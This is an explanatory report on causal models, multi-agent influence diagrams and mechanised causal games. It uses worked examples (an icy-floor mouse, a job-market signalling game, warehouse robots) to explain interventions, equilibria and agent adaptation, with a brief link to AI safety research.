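# Translating between causal models and game-theoretic influence diagrams

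## What does a causal model say, and what does a game diagram say?

A causal model describes mathematically how the variables in a system depend on one another, so that one can work out what happens when someone intervenes to change one of them. A game-theoretic influence diagram describes a decision problem by specifying which variables an agent controls, what the agent knows when it chooses, and which outcomes it wants. Both can describe the same situation. For example, a firm that sets a price is a node in an economist's causal graph and a player in a game theorist's diagram, and the two drawings may look almost alike.

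Translating correctly between causal models and game diagrams has become a practical problem in AI safety research. Researchers draw influence diagrams of machine-learning systems to predict what a system trained on some objective will try to influence, and a wrong diagram leads to wrong predictions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complained that modellers often assume their causal model without much justification. They proposed deriving the diagram from experiments instead, and gave algorithms that translate in both directions. Understanding what these algorithms have to do requires knowing what each kind of model contains.

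### Graphs, equations and interventions

Causal models and game diagrams are both built on a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The descendants of A are all the nodes that can be reached from A by following arrows. In a causal graph, each arrow stands for direct causal influence.

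A structural causal model (SCM), the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, adds an equation for every variable. Each equation computes a variable's value from its parents and its own noise term. The equations are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the noise, which nobody observes or manipulates. The models below also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another.

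Kenton and colleagues use a small example that will come up often in this report. A mouse sits in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right (the variable D), but the floor is icy. Its final position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75; otherwise it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse gets a utility U of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U. The cheese's location is the noise term in the equation for U, so it has no node of its own here.

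Suppose the mouse always heads right, so the equation for D is "D = right". The model is now a complete SCM, and we can use it to calculate probabilities, such as how often the mouse eats. The mouse eats if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), for a total probability of 0.70.

Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model also covers interventions. A hard intervention, written do(X = right), replaces the equation for X with a constant, as if somebody had picked up the mouse and put it in the right-hand square. The arrow from D to X disappears, because the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. Every equation downstream stays the same, so the mouse now finds the cheese with probability 0.9. A soft intervention replaces the equation for X with a different one, which may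 still depend on X's parents. For example, salting the ice might raise p from 0.75 to 0.95. The mouse's position then still follows its choice, but more reliably, and a mouse that chooses right finds the cheese with probability 0.86.

An SCM can also be used to answer counterfactual questions, which combine an observation with an intervention. Suppose the mouse headed right and found nothing. Would it have eaten had it headed left? Pearl's method has three steps: update the noise distribution given what happened, change the equation, and recompute. Here, either the mouse kept its footing and the cheese was on the left, or it slipped left and the cheese was on the right. If the mouse is sent left with the same footing and the same cheese position, it reaches the cheese in both cases. It would therefore certainly have eaten, whereas a mouse sent left without this evidence eats only 30% of the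 time. The calculation requires the equations because probabilities alone would not determine the noise values on that occasion.

Another tool, d-separation, uses the graph without any numbers. It tests whether learning one variable can tell us anything about another, given what we already know. A path is any route between two nodes that follows arrows forwards or backwards, and information flows along only some paths.

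- In a chain, such as D → X → U, information flows until we observe the middle node. Once we know where the mouse ended up, its original choice carries no further news about whether it ate.
- In a collider, where two arrows meet, the reverse holds. Give the cheese its own node C for a moment, so that X → U ← C. The mouse's position tells us nothing about where the cheese is. But if we learn that the mouse ate, position gives the location of the cheese away completely.

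A fork, in which one node is the common cause of two others, behaves like a chain. A set of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider with neither its middle node nor any of that node's descendants in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. The two variables are then independent given that set, whatever the model's probabilities are. If some path stays open, they are dependent given that set for at least one choice of probabilities, though perhaps not for the model's actual ones.

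### Decisions, utilities and equilibria

An influence diagram uses the same kind of graph, with three kinds of node. Chance nodes (circles) work like the variables of a causal model, and each has a probability distribution or an equation given its parents. Decision nodes (squares) have no equation. Utility nodes (diamonds) have numerical values, and each agent tries to maximise the sum of its own utility nodes. When there are several agents, colours show which decision and utility nodes belong to each agent.

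An arrow into a decision is an information edge, which means the agent sees the parent variable's value before it chooses. If a variable has no arrow into the decision, the agent must choose without observing it.

A game diagram doesn't specify how the agent chooses an action at a decision node. The agent supplies this with a decision rule, which assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each thing the agent might observe. An agent's decision rules together make up its policy, and the policies of all the agents form a policy profile. A full policy profile completes the model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this explicit for a single decision, where choosing a policy turns the model into an ordinary SCM that allows all the usual interventions.

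It also makes expected utility well defined, since every variable now has a distribution. The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its decision rule comes down to the probability with which it goes right. The two pure options give:

EU(right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

EU(left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

The difference factorises as (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A mouse that goes right with probability r gets 0.30 + 0.40r on average, so it should go right every time.

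The factorised form is more useful than the numbers because it shows how the sign depends on p and q together. Right is the better choice if p and q are both above one half or both below it. When both are below, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so the mouse should aim away from the cheese. If one is above and the other below, left is better. If either is exactly one half, the choice makes no difference. The better choice therefore depends on the rest of the system, and it can flip when the ice or the cheese changes.

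When there is more than one agent, an agent's best policy usually depends on what the others do. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected utility while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest.

Some Nash equilibria rely on threats that nobody would carry out. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two warehouse robots. Robot one fills orders and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something one time in three. Robot two sees how robot one moves and then decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any breakage, but it uses energy, which lowers robot two's payoff by 1, and it may get in robot one's way. Robot two receives 6 if everything ends up in good repair. After a quick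 move, it does better to patrol, which gives it 5 rather than an average of 4. After a slow move, nothing is broken, so it gets 5 if it patrols and 6 if it doesn't. Yet it is a Nash equilibrium for robot one to move quickly and robot two to patrol whatever robot one does. Planning to patrol after a slow move doesn't lower robot two's payoff in this equilibrium, because robot one never moves slowly.

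Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such cases out. A subgame is a part of the game that can be solved on its own. A profile is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Robot two must therefore patrol only after a quick move.

John Nash's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium in any finite game, provided that agents may randomise over whole policies, each using a single random draw to coordinate all its later choices. Decision rules in an influence diagram randomise separately at each decision, and Hammond and colleagues show that a game can then have no Nash equilibrium. Perfect recall, which means that no agent forgets its own earlier moves or what it knew when it made them, is enough to restore the guarantee.

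### A game with two players: the job market

The mouse example has only one agent, but much of what makes translation hard appears only when agents respond to each other. The standard example of this comes from Hammond and colleagues, who adapt a classic signalling game. Chance determines whether a worker's temperament (T) is hard-working or lazy, and in the worked version each has probability one half. The worker knows T and decides whether to go to university (D1). The firm's automated hiring system then receives information about whether the worker has a degree, but not about the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job (D2).

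A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker and loses 2 if it hires a lazy one. It loses 1 if it turns away a hard worker and nothing if it turns away a lazy one. University doesn't affect the worker's productivity in this game, so education affects the firm's payoff only through whom the firm hires.

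| Temperament (T) | Education (D1) | Firm's choice (D2) | Worker's utility (U1) | Firm's utility (U2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard-working | university | offer | 4 | 3 |
| hard-working | university | reject | −1 | −1 |
| hard-working | none | offer | 5 | 3 |
| hard-working | none | reject | 0 | −1 |
| lazy | university | offer | 3 | −2 |
| lazy | university | reject | −2 | 0 |
| lazy | none | offer | 5 | −2 |
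| lazy | none | reject | 0 | 0 |

The diagram has five nodes, with information edges from T to D1 and from D1 to D2. The worker's utility U1 has T, D1 and D2 as parents, and the firm's utility U2 has T and D2. The whole game depends on there being no edge from T to D2.

A decision rule for the worker fixes a probability of studying for each temperament, and a decision rule for the firm fixes a probability of an offer for each level of education. Write these rules as π1 and π2, and the probability of any course of events is a simple product:

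Pr(t, d1, d2) = Pr(t) × π1(d1 | t) × π2(d2 | d1)

We can learn something from the graph before anyone picks a rule. Every path from T to D2 either runs through D1 as a link in a chain or has a collider at one of the utilities. So under every pair of rules, once we know whether the worker has a degree, the firm's offer gives us no further information about temperament.

The example also shows why observing a degree differs from intervening to impose one. If hard-working people study more often than lazy ones, then a degree is evidence of hard work. If somebody forces a worker through university, the degree is no longer evidence of hard work, because the intervention has cut the arrow from T to D1. An ordinary SCM does not need to specify whether the firm knows that the degree was forced and adjusts its hiring.

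### How the two traditions met

Influence diagrams began in decision analysis, to help people make better decisions. They did not in general have a causal meaning. An arrow between two chance nodes might represent causation or just be a convenient way to write down a correlation. The difference often doesn't matter for choosing the best action, as long as the diagram correctly represents the consequences of the decision itself.

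In the 1990s David Heckerman and Ross Shachter tried to give influence diagrams a causal reading. Heckerman (2013), *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a conference paper from that decade that went online much later, already uses the term "causal influence diagram" for a special class of diagrams that can represent cause. The related *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013), also older than its online date, starts from unresponsiveness. Roughly, a variable is unresponsive to a decision if it would have come out the same whatever the decision-maker had done. On this account, causal claims are always relative to a set of decisions. This departs from the usual view and has the advantage of not requiring a causal explanation for every dependency in the model.

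*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* sets out the graphical counterpart, an influence diagram in "canonical form". Every chance node that responds to a decision must be a descendant of a decision, and every such descendant must be deterministic. Any remaining uncertainty moves into extra "mapping variables" that do not respond to the decision. For the mouse, the mapping variable for position would record, before the mouse chooses, where it will land if it goes left and where it will land if it goes right. A mapping variable is very close to the noise term of an SCM, and Heckerman's paper on unresponsiveness establishes a correspondence between canonical form and Pearl's theory.

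The statistician Philip Dawid made two further contributions in 2002. Everitt and colleagues credit him with the hybrid they use, in which chance and utility nodes have equations and decision nodes have none until an agent picks one. He also drew graphs in which each variable has an additional parent for the parameters of its distribution. Kenton and colleagues note that he acknowledged there could be links between these parameter nodes but did not study them. It later turned out that these links can reveal the presence of agents.

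Game diagrams developed separately. In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), whose decision and utility nodes belong to several agents, to make games easier to solve computationally. A sequential game is traditionally drawn as a tree that branches at every move, and the tree grows quickly. The tree for the job market example has seven branching points and eight endings, while the diagram has five nodes. A tree also has to mark which branching points look the same to a player, whereas a MAID omits the arrow into the player's decision from whatever the player can't observe. Koller and Milch used the graph to work out which decisions depend on which others, so that a game could be solved piece by piece. They did not claim that the arrows between chance nodes were causal.

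AI safety gave people a reason to join the two lines of work. Everitt and colleagues used influence diagrams for a new purpose, to predict how a machine-learning system would behave if training made it good at its objective. For this they required the arrows to reflect the causal structure of the environment. Such a diagram with one decision-maker is called a causal influence diagram. Hammond and colleagues did the same for MAIDs and called the result a causal game. Whatever policies the agents in a causal game adopt, the resulting model must be a causal one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *Discovering Agents* builds on that work, though it appeared before the final version. It examines what evidence would justify drawing the diagram, which the earlier papers take as given.

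*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) still defines a causal game as a MAID in which every strategy profile induces a causal Bayesian network, that is, a causal graph with probabilities in place of equations. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) instead start from an SCM and build a concurrent game structure, a model in which a system moves from state to state as agents act. Each move corresponds to an intervention on a variable that some agent controls. Their method takes as given which variables agents control, which is the question Kenton and colleagues most want to answer.

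### What is missing on each side

The SCM in which the mouse always heads right contains the equation "D = right" and nothing about cheese being desirable. A clockwork toy that can only roll to the right would have exactly the same SCM, with the same answers to every question about position and cheese. If the cheese is moved so that q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the change is a soft intervention on U in the SCM. The equation for D stays the same, and the predicted chance of finding cheese falls from 0.70 to 0.30. This prediction is correct for the toy, but a mouse that learns of the change will go left and still find cheese 70% of the time. The prediction is wrong for the mouse because the SCM does not represent goals. U is a variable like any other, and the fixed equation for D leaves out the mouse's reason for going right.

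The influence diagram shows that the mouse controls D and wants U, but it doesn't show that the mouse goes right. To get that, somebody has to solve the diagram under an assumption about how the agent chooses, which the diagram also leaves out. Hammond and colleagues make this complaint about game-theoretic models in general, which traditionally present a game as an object to be solved and keep the solving procedure outside it. The omission matters little for a lone mouse that maximises expected utility, but it is more serious in the job market. The firm's best hiring rule depends on how workers decide about university, the workers' best rule depends on how the firm hires, and both may shift if the share of hard workers in the population changes. The diagram has no arrows for these dependencies because it has nodes for what the agents do but none for the rules they follow. Kenton and colleagues,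 like Hammond and colleagues, add those nodes and call them mechanism variables, and every translation between the two kinds of model uses them.

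## What must be added to a multi-agent influence diagram before it answers causal questions?

Once every agent in a MAID has a policy, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. The MAID therefore gives one joint distribution for each policy profile. These distributions are enough to compute expected utilities and find equilibria, but not to predict what an intervention would do. The arrows between chance nodes only have to reproduce the right probabilities, and more than one arrangement of arrows can usually do so.

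Decisions are a partial exception. An agent that chooses an action sets its own node from outside, much as an intervention would, so a MAID must already predict the effects of each choice correctly. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues place MAIDs somewhere between models of association and models of intervention. But a MAID may give wrong answers about interventions on chance nodes.

### Two diagrams of the same game

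A game has one agent and two coins, X and Y. Each coin is fair on its own, and the two match with probability 0.8. The agent sees Y, chooses a value D, and receives a payoff U of 1 if D = X and 0 otherwise. We can draw this game with either X → Y or Y → X. Both diagrams also include the arrows Y → D, X → U and D → U.

Both diagrams give each matching pair of coins probability 0.4 and each mismatched pair 0.1. The agent can choose among four deterministic rules. On average, copying Y earns 0.8, naming the opposite of Y earns 0.2, and each of the two rules that always name the same value earns 0.5. These averages are the same in both diagrams, so someone who only wants to advise the agent can use either.

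Suppose an intervention sets Y to 1 and the agent still copies Y. If the true structure is X → Y, the intervention cuts that arrow and X remains a fair coin, so the agent wins with probability 0.5. If the true structure is Y → X, X still depends on Y, so the agent wins with probability 0.8. If the intervention instead sets X to 1, the agent wins with probability 0.8 under X → Y and 0.5 under Y → X.

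If X → Y, even an agent that knows about the intervention cannot do better than 0.5 under do(Y = 1), because Y then gives no information about X. Watching more rounds of the game would not have revealed the direction of the arrow, since the diagrams imply the same observations under every policy.

Both diagrams are wrong as causal models if a hidden third variable drives both coins. Forcing one coin then does not affect the other, and the copying agent wins half the time under either intervention. The two-coin diagram is still a valid MAID, but it needs the third variable as a node to be a correct causal model.

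### What the causal reading requires

A MAID is a causal game only if every policy profile turns it into a causal Bayesian network. Such a network must give the right probabilities under every hard intervention, which fixes the values of some variables and leaves every other variable's distribution given its parents unchanged. The condition must cover all policy profiles because the person drawing the diagram doesn't yet know which one the agents will use.

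Turning a MAID into a causal game may therefore leave its nodes, arrows and probabilities unchanged. The modeller adds a claim about what would happen if someone intervened, and this claim needs support from experiments or from knowledge of how the system works.

Hammond and colleagues arrange the models in a grid, with Pearl's three kinds of causal question on one axis and the number of agents on the other.

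| Questions the model can answer | No agents | One agent | Many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association: what does seeing this tell us? | Bayesian network | influence diagram | MAID |
| Intervention: what if somebody changes this? | causal Bayesian network | causal influence diagram | causal game |
| Counterfactual: what would have happened instead? | structural causal model (SCM) | structural causal influence model | structural causal game |

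Each step down the grid requires stronger assumptions. Any question that can be answered with one model can also be answered with the models below it, so an SCM also serves as a causal Bayesian network and a plain Bayesian network. Each step to the right makes the model more general by allowing more agents. For example, the mouse's causal influence diagram is a causal game with one agent.

The first two rows can give different answers even when all the arrows are correct. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* illustrates this with a state that wants to deter an attack. Its military capabilities are strong or weak with equal probability, and it can send an explicit threat or a vague one. In one equilibrium, it threatens explicitly only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when it is weak. The state gets 1 if there is no attack and −1 if it is attacked while weak. If we observe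 an explicit threat, we can infer that the state is strong and expect a payoff of 1. If its allies force it to make an explicit threat regardless of its strength, it is weak half the time, and the expected payoff is 0.

### Structural causal games and how agents randomise

The bottom row requires a structural causal game, which gives every variable, including decisions, its own noise term and makes every chance and utility node a deterministic function of its parents and its noise. Decision nodes have no such function until the agents supply deterministic rules for them, which may depend on the noise. With those rules, the game becomes a structural causal model (SCM).

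Agents who randomise make this harder. Suppose a firm hires half of all graduates and half of everyone else. It might toss one coin per applicant and hire on heads, whatever the applicant's education. It might use separate coins for graduates and non-graduates. Or it might toss one coin per applicant and hire graduates on heads and non-graduates on tails. The hiring probabilities are the same in all three cases. But if the firm has rejected an applicant without a degree, the probability that it would have hired her with one is 0 under the first procedure, 1/2 under the second and 1 under the third.

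Assumptions about rationality determine at most the probabilities of a firm's choices, not the procedure that produces them. Hammond and colleagues note that infinitely many functions typically produce the same probabilities. By convention, they treat an agent's randomisation as independent across decision rules and across the situations it might observe, as with the separate coins. This preserves the idea that an agent randomises afresh at each decision, and it makes each probabilistic rule correspond to exactly one deterministic rule with noise. The convention is a modelling choice, so someone who knows how the firm really tosses its coins should use that knowledge instead. For questions about interventions alone, an ordinary causal game avoids the problem and requires less knowledge.

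### Filling in a policy

The simplest way to turn a game into a causal model is to pick a policy profile and use it as the equations for the decision nodes, as with "D = right" in the mouse example.

One can also fill in the decision rules of only some agents and leave the others free. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defines this partial version, in which the filled-in decisions become chance nodes and a smaller game remains. In the job market, suppose the firm's rule is to hire only graduates. The worker then faces a one-agent problem. Studying brings a hard-working worker 4 and a lazy one 3, and not studying brings either of them 0, so both study.

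For the whole game we have to decide which profile to write in, and theory may not single one out. When half of all workers are hard-working, Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of Nash equilibrium in the job market:

- Nobody studies, and the firm hires applicants without degrees. It may do anything at all with graduates, since none turn up. The worker's expected utility is 5.
- Lazy workers never study and hard-working ones study half the time. The firm hires every graduate and four-fifths of the rest. The worker expects 4.
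- Everybody studies, and the firm hires graduates. It would hire somebody without a degree at most three-fifths of the time. The worker expects 3.5.

Each equilibrium produces a different causal model. Suppose somebody forces a worker through university without the firm knowing. In the second and third equilibria the firm hires graduates, so the worker gets 4 or 3 depending on temperament, which averages 3.5. In the first, the result depends on what the firm would do with a graduate, and the average can lie anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer such questions with a set of values, and in this case they list the set's two extremes. One can then ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, report the best and worst cases, or put probabilities on the equilibria. Observations can also narrow the set. Seeing a worker choose to study rules out the first equilibrium,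 and the worker's expected utility is then 4 in the second and 3.5 in the third.

We compute counterfactuals from the filled-in model in the same way. For example, we can ask how a worker without a degree in the second equilibrium would have fared with one. Lazy workers never study, so the lack of a degree lowers the probability that she is hard-working from one half to one third. If we give her the degree and the firm hires her, her expected utility is (1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 3), or about 3.33. Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer. That is correct for the first equilibrium if the firm would hire any graduate, but in the second it ignores the missing degree as evidence about her temperament.

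The mouse example showed that a model with the policy filled in doesn't account for the mouse adapting. When q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, falls to 0.1, the model predicts a 0.30 chance of finding cheese, but a mouse that adapts has a 0.70 chance. With "right" filled in, the predicted chance is 0.25 + 0.5q. This is correct when q is at least one half, because right is still a best choice there. Below one half, the prediction is too low by 0.5 − q. An experimenter who varied q only between 0.6 and 0.9 would not detect the error.

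The filled-in model is also correct at q = 0.1 if the mouse cannot find out about the change. If the mouse does find out, one has to solve the diagram again to predict its behavior.

### To a game tree and back

Most of game theory uses trees, so it matters whether anything goes missing when a game moves between a tree and a MAID. The 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues gives procedures for both directions. The one from MAID to tree builds on earlier work by Koller and Milch:

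1. List the chance and decision variables in an order that respects the arrows, so that parents come before their children.
2. Branch on each variable in turn. At a chance variable, label the branches with its probabilities given the values already on the path. At a decision, label them with the available actions.
3. Put two branching points of the same decision into one information set, meaning that the player can't tell them apart, exactly when the paths to them agree on everything the decision observes.
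4. At the end of each path, add up each agent's utility nodes to get its payoff.

Several orders of the variables may be consistent with the arrows, so one MAID can yield several trees. A tree can also be exponentially larger than the MAID, because it needs a separate branching point for each situation in which a variable might arise. A shorter tree branches only on decisions and the variables agents observe when making them, and averages over the rest. For the warehouse robots, this leaves out the breakage and reduces the number of endings from eight to four. The shorter tree is enough to find the equilibria, but it may not contain enough information to rebuild the MAID.

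Converting a tree to a MAID requires information the tree doesn't contain. The job market tree has two branching points for the worker and four for the firm. We know that the worker's two are the same choice, whether to go to university, made by people of different temperaments. Hammond and colleagues call a group of branching points that represent one variable an intervention set, and the modeller has to supply these groups. Every member of a group must offer the same number of branches, no path may pass through a group twice, and all paths to a group must pass through the same earlier groups. If the modeller supplies no groups, the procedure makes a separate decision node for each information set, which gives the job market four decision nodes instead of two.

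Given the groups, the procedure produces a unique MAID. It merges each group into one node, draws arrows into each node from everything earlier in the tree, and then deletes the arrows into decisions from whatever the player can't observe. Followed literally, the procedure adds an arrow from education to the firm's utility that the original diagram lacks. The payoffs are still right, but the graph no longer shows that the firm doesn't care about education for its own sake.

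A multi-agent influence diagram needs extra nodes to represent forgetful players. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver on a motorway with two exits can't tell which one he has reached. He has to use the same rule at both, but if the rule is to toss a coin, he may drive past the first exit and leave at the second. One decision node can't record both outcomes. The 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues therefore uses one node for the driver's rule and a separate chance node for his action at each exit.

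A tree and a MAID are equivalent if each agent's strategies in the tree correspond one to one with its policies in the MAID, and matching profiles give every agent the same expected utility. Merging can create combinations of observations that no path through the tree reaches, and policies that differ only on those combinations count as the same. Hammond and colleagues prove that both procedures produce equivalent games. Nash equilibria carry over in both directions, as do trembling-hand perfect equilibria, which are roughly those that survive small mistakes by the players.

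A subgame-perfect equilibrium of the MAID is also one in the tree, but the reverse may not hold, because every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the MAID and the MAID may have more. In a tree, a subgame must contain everything that follows its starting point and can't include only part of an information set. A MAID subgame must instead contain every variable whose distribution or decision rule could affect the best choices inside it, along with everything on a directed path between two of its members. It can often leave out a variable the player can't see, because the graph shows that the variable makes no difference to the player's best choice.

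Hammond and colleagues illustrate this by changing the job market so that the firm cares about education but not temperament. The tree still has no proper subgame (one smaller than the whole game), because the firm's information sets join branches with different temperaments. But the MAID contains three smaller diagrams that can be solved separately, each with two subgames.

Suppose the firm gains 3 from hiring a graduate, loses 2 from hiring anybody else, and gets 0 from a rejection. It is a Nash equilibrium for nobody to study and for the firm to reject everyone. No worker wants to pay for a degree that won't lead to a job, and the firm loses nothing by rejecting graduates because it never meets one. In the tree, this equilibrium is subgame-perfect because there is no smaller subgame. In the MAID, the firm's decision about a graduate is its own subgame, and the firm does better there by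 hiring. That rules out this equilibrium and leaves the one in which everybody studies and the firm hires only graduates. Solving the MAID's subgames one at a time also never takes longer than solving the full tree, and in many cases is exponentially faster, according to the 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues.

None of these results preserves the direction of causation. The two coin diagrams have the same policies with the same payoffs, so both are equivalent to the same tree, even though turning a coin by hand has different effects in each diagram. A tree can also be read causally if the modeller requires it to match the effects of every hard intervention. But Hammond and colleagues point out that a tree puts all its variables in a single order, so an intervention can make a variable depend only on earlier ones. Trees with the same probabilities can also give different counterfactual answers.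 To prevent this, the modeller has to move all the randomness into noise variables at the top of the tree, as in a structural causal game.

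## How can a causal model show that agents adapt?

A causal game with fixed policies can't predict how a firm will hire once it learns of a change. To predict this, the model must include the hiring rule as a variable, with arrows into it from whatever the firm takes into account. Hammond et al. and Kenton et al. both build such models, which they call mechanised.

### Adding the mechanisms

The construction starts from the ordinary graph, whose nodes now go by the name of object-level variables. It takes three steps.

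1. Give every object-level variable one new parent, its mechanism variable. The value of a mechanism variable is a whole rule for how the object-level variable depends on its other parents. For a chance or utility node this is a table of probabilities or payoffs, and for a decision it is the decision rule.
2. Draw an arrow from each mechanism variable to the object-level variable it governs. Kenton and colleagues call these arrows functional edges.
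3. Draw an arrow from one mechanism variable to another wherever a change in one would directly change the other. These are the mechanism edges.

The mouse example has three mechanism variables, which represent the reliability of the mouse's footing (p), the chance that the cheese is on the right (q), and the mouse's decision rule. The best rule depends on both p and q, so mechanism edges run from the mechanisms of X and U into the mechanism of D. These edges point the opposite way from the object-level arrows D → X → U because the mouse chooses before it moves, but its decision rule depends on what moving will do.

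The job market model has five mechanism variables. The firm's hiring rule responds to the share of hard workers in the population, the firm's payoffs and the worker's decision rule. The worker's rule responds to the worker's payoffs and the hiring rule. No edge runs from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows the hiring rule gains nothing by also knowing the firm's payoffs. Those payoffs can still affect the worker's rule indirectly, by changing the hiring rule.

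Whether the share of hard workers has an edge into the worker's rule depends on what we require of a rational worker. If the rule only has to be a best response, Hammond and colleagues draw the edge, because the set of best responses depends on the share. When there are no hard workers, for example, a best response may specify anything for a hard worker, since the case never arises. If the rule must be optimal in every situation, including those that never occur, there is no edge, because workers know their own temperament and the share makes no difference to them. Hammond and colleagues give a graphical test for each requirement, and the test for the stricter one is s-reachability.

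In the job market example, the worker's and the firm's decision rules each have an arrow to the other. Such cycles are allowed among mechanisms but never among object-level variables. The cycle works like a pair of simultaneous equations, not a sequence of changes over time. Each rule has to be a good reply to the other, and there can be one solution, several or none.

### One decision rule or several

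Hammond and colleagues start from a game whose decisions and utilities are already labelled. For each decision they add a rationality relation, which lists the decision rules the agent might adopt under each setting of the mechanisms that point into its rule. The list may contain many rules but can't be empty. Under the best-response relation, the only rule listed for a mouse with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9 is to go right. If q = 0.5, every rule is listed.

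A policy profile that satisfies all the relations at once is a rational outcome. When every agent has a single decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Other relations can describe an agent that accepts any payoff within a small margin of the best, or one that minimises its own utility. "Rational" here means only that the agent chooses as the modeller has specified. A mechanised game therefore represents a set of causal models, one for each rational outcome.

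Kenton and colleagues want to find out which variables are decisions, so they can't label them at the start. Their mechanised SCM contains object-level variables and an equal number of mechanism variables, and it doesn't label D as a decision or U as a utility. They infer the labels afterwards from the pattern of mechanism edges, especially the terminal edges, which show what an agent cares about for its own sake.

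Their model describes mechanisms with ordinary equations instead of relations. Their procedure also takes one probability distribution for each intervention, so the model needs a unique solution. Two assumptions help make the solution unique: agents play best responses in every situation they could face, and each agent has a fixed ranking of decision rules that it uses only to break ties. Uniqueness gives each question a single answer instead of a set, but it can be a strong assumption in games with several equilibria, as the job market example will show.

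### Interventions that agents know about

The mechanised graph shows the difference between pre-policy and post-policy interventions. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and its effects travel along the mechanism edges, so agents can adapt their decision rules. A post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable. No arrows lead from object-level variables to mechanism variables, so every decision rule stays the same. For example, moving the cheese is a pre-policy intervention if the mouse knows about it and a post-policy intervention if it doesn't.

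One computes a pre-policy answer by changing the game before solving it, and a post-policy answer by making the change after solving it.

Hammond and colleagues stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know, not in timing as the names suggest. If a firm writes its hiring rule a year after a reform without having heard of it, the reform is still a post-policy intervention. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) gives the example of a supply chain in which one company's production breaks down. The effect on the whole chain depends on how the other companies adjust, and therefore on whether they know about the breakdown.

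It is less obvious how an experimenter could change or measure a mechanism variable. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of repeated play, in which the mouse is in the same three squares each round and learns only from earlier rounds. Salting the ice in every round is a mechanism intervention, because the mouse has time to notice, whereas salting it in a single round after the mouse has finished learning is an object-level intervention. The experimenter can measure the mouse's decision rule by watching many rounds once its behaviour has settled, although an exact measurement would take infinitely many. This approach doesn't help with a decision that somebody makes only once.

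### Sending everyone to university

The job market shows how much the firm's knowledge can matter. The figures below use Hammond and colleagues' payoffs but assume that 20% of workers are hard-working, rather than the half assumed in their calculations.

Suppose the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability m. Its expected payoff is 3m − 2(1 − m) = 5m − 2 from hiring and −m from rejecting. It should therefore hire if m is above one third and reject if m is below that, while either choice is equally good at exactly one third.

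In one equilibrium, every hard worker and half of the lazy workers go to university, and the firm hires graduates with probability 0.4 and rejects everyone else. Out of 100 workers, 20 hard-working and 40 lazy ones get degrees. A graduate is therefore hard-working with probability 20/60 = 1/3, and the firm is willing to hire some graduates and reject others. It rejects applicants without a degree because they are all lazy. A degree is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to a worker. This equals a lazy worker's cost of studying, so lazy workers are indifferent between studying and not studying, while a hard worker gains 1 by studying. Workers' average payoff is (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.2.

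Now somebody sends every worker to university. The average cost of studying is (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 2) = 1.8.

- If the firm doesn't know, it goes on hiring graduates with probability 0.4. The worker's average payoff is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, the same as before, because the extra students are lazy workers for whom studying breaks even.
- If the firm knows, it realises that a graduate is now hard-working with probability only 0.2. This is below one third, so it hires nobody, and the worker's average payoff is −1.8.

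The firm has good reason to adapt, because it loses 0.2 on average by turning everyone away and would lose 0.52 by keeping its old rule.

This game also has equilibria in which nobody studies. The firm rejects applicants without degrees and would hire a graduate with a probability of at most 0.2, so workers get 0. If somebody sends everyone to university without telling the firm, the worker's average payoff is between −1.8 and −0.8, depending on what the firm had planned to do with graduates. Since there are no other equilibria, the full post-policy answer is 0.2 or anything from −1.8 to −0.8. In this game, allowing for adaptation makes the prediction more precise. The pre-policy answer is −1.8 whichever equilibrium the agents started from, because an informed firm responds to the new situation regardless of its old plans.

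Adaptation can also help the worker. When half the workers are hard-working, a firm that knows everybody has to study will hire every graduate, since one half is above the threshold of one third. The worker then gets 3.5 on average, whereas the equilibria for a firm that doesn't know gave a range from −1.5 to 3.5. So a modeller who forgets that the firm can adapt will tend to overrate compulsory university when few workers are hard-working and underrate it when half are.

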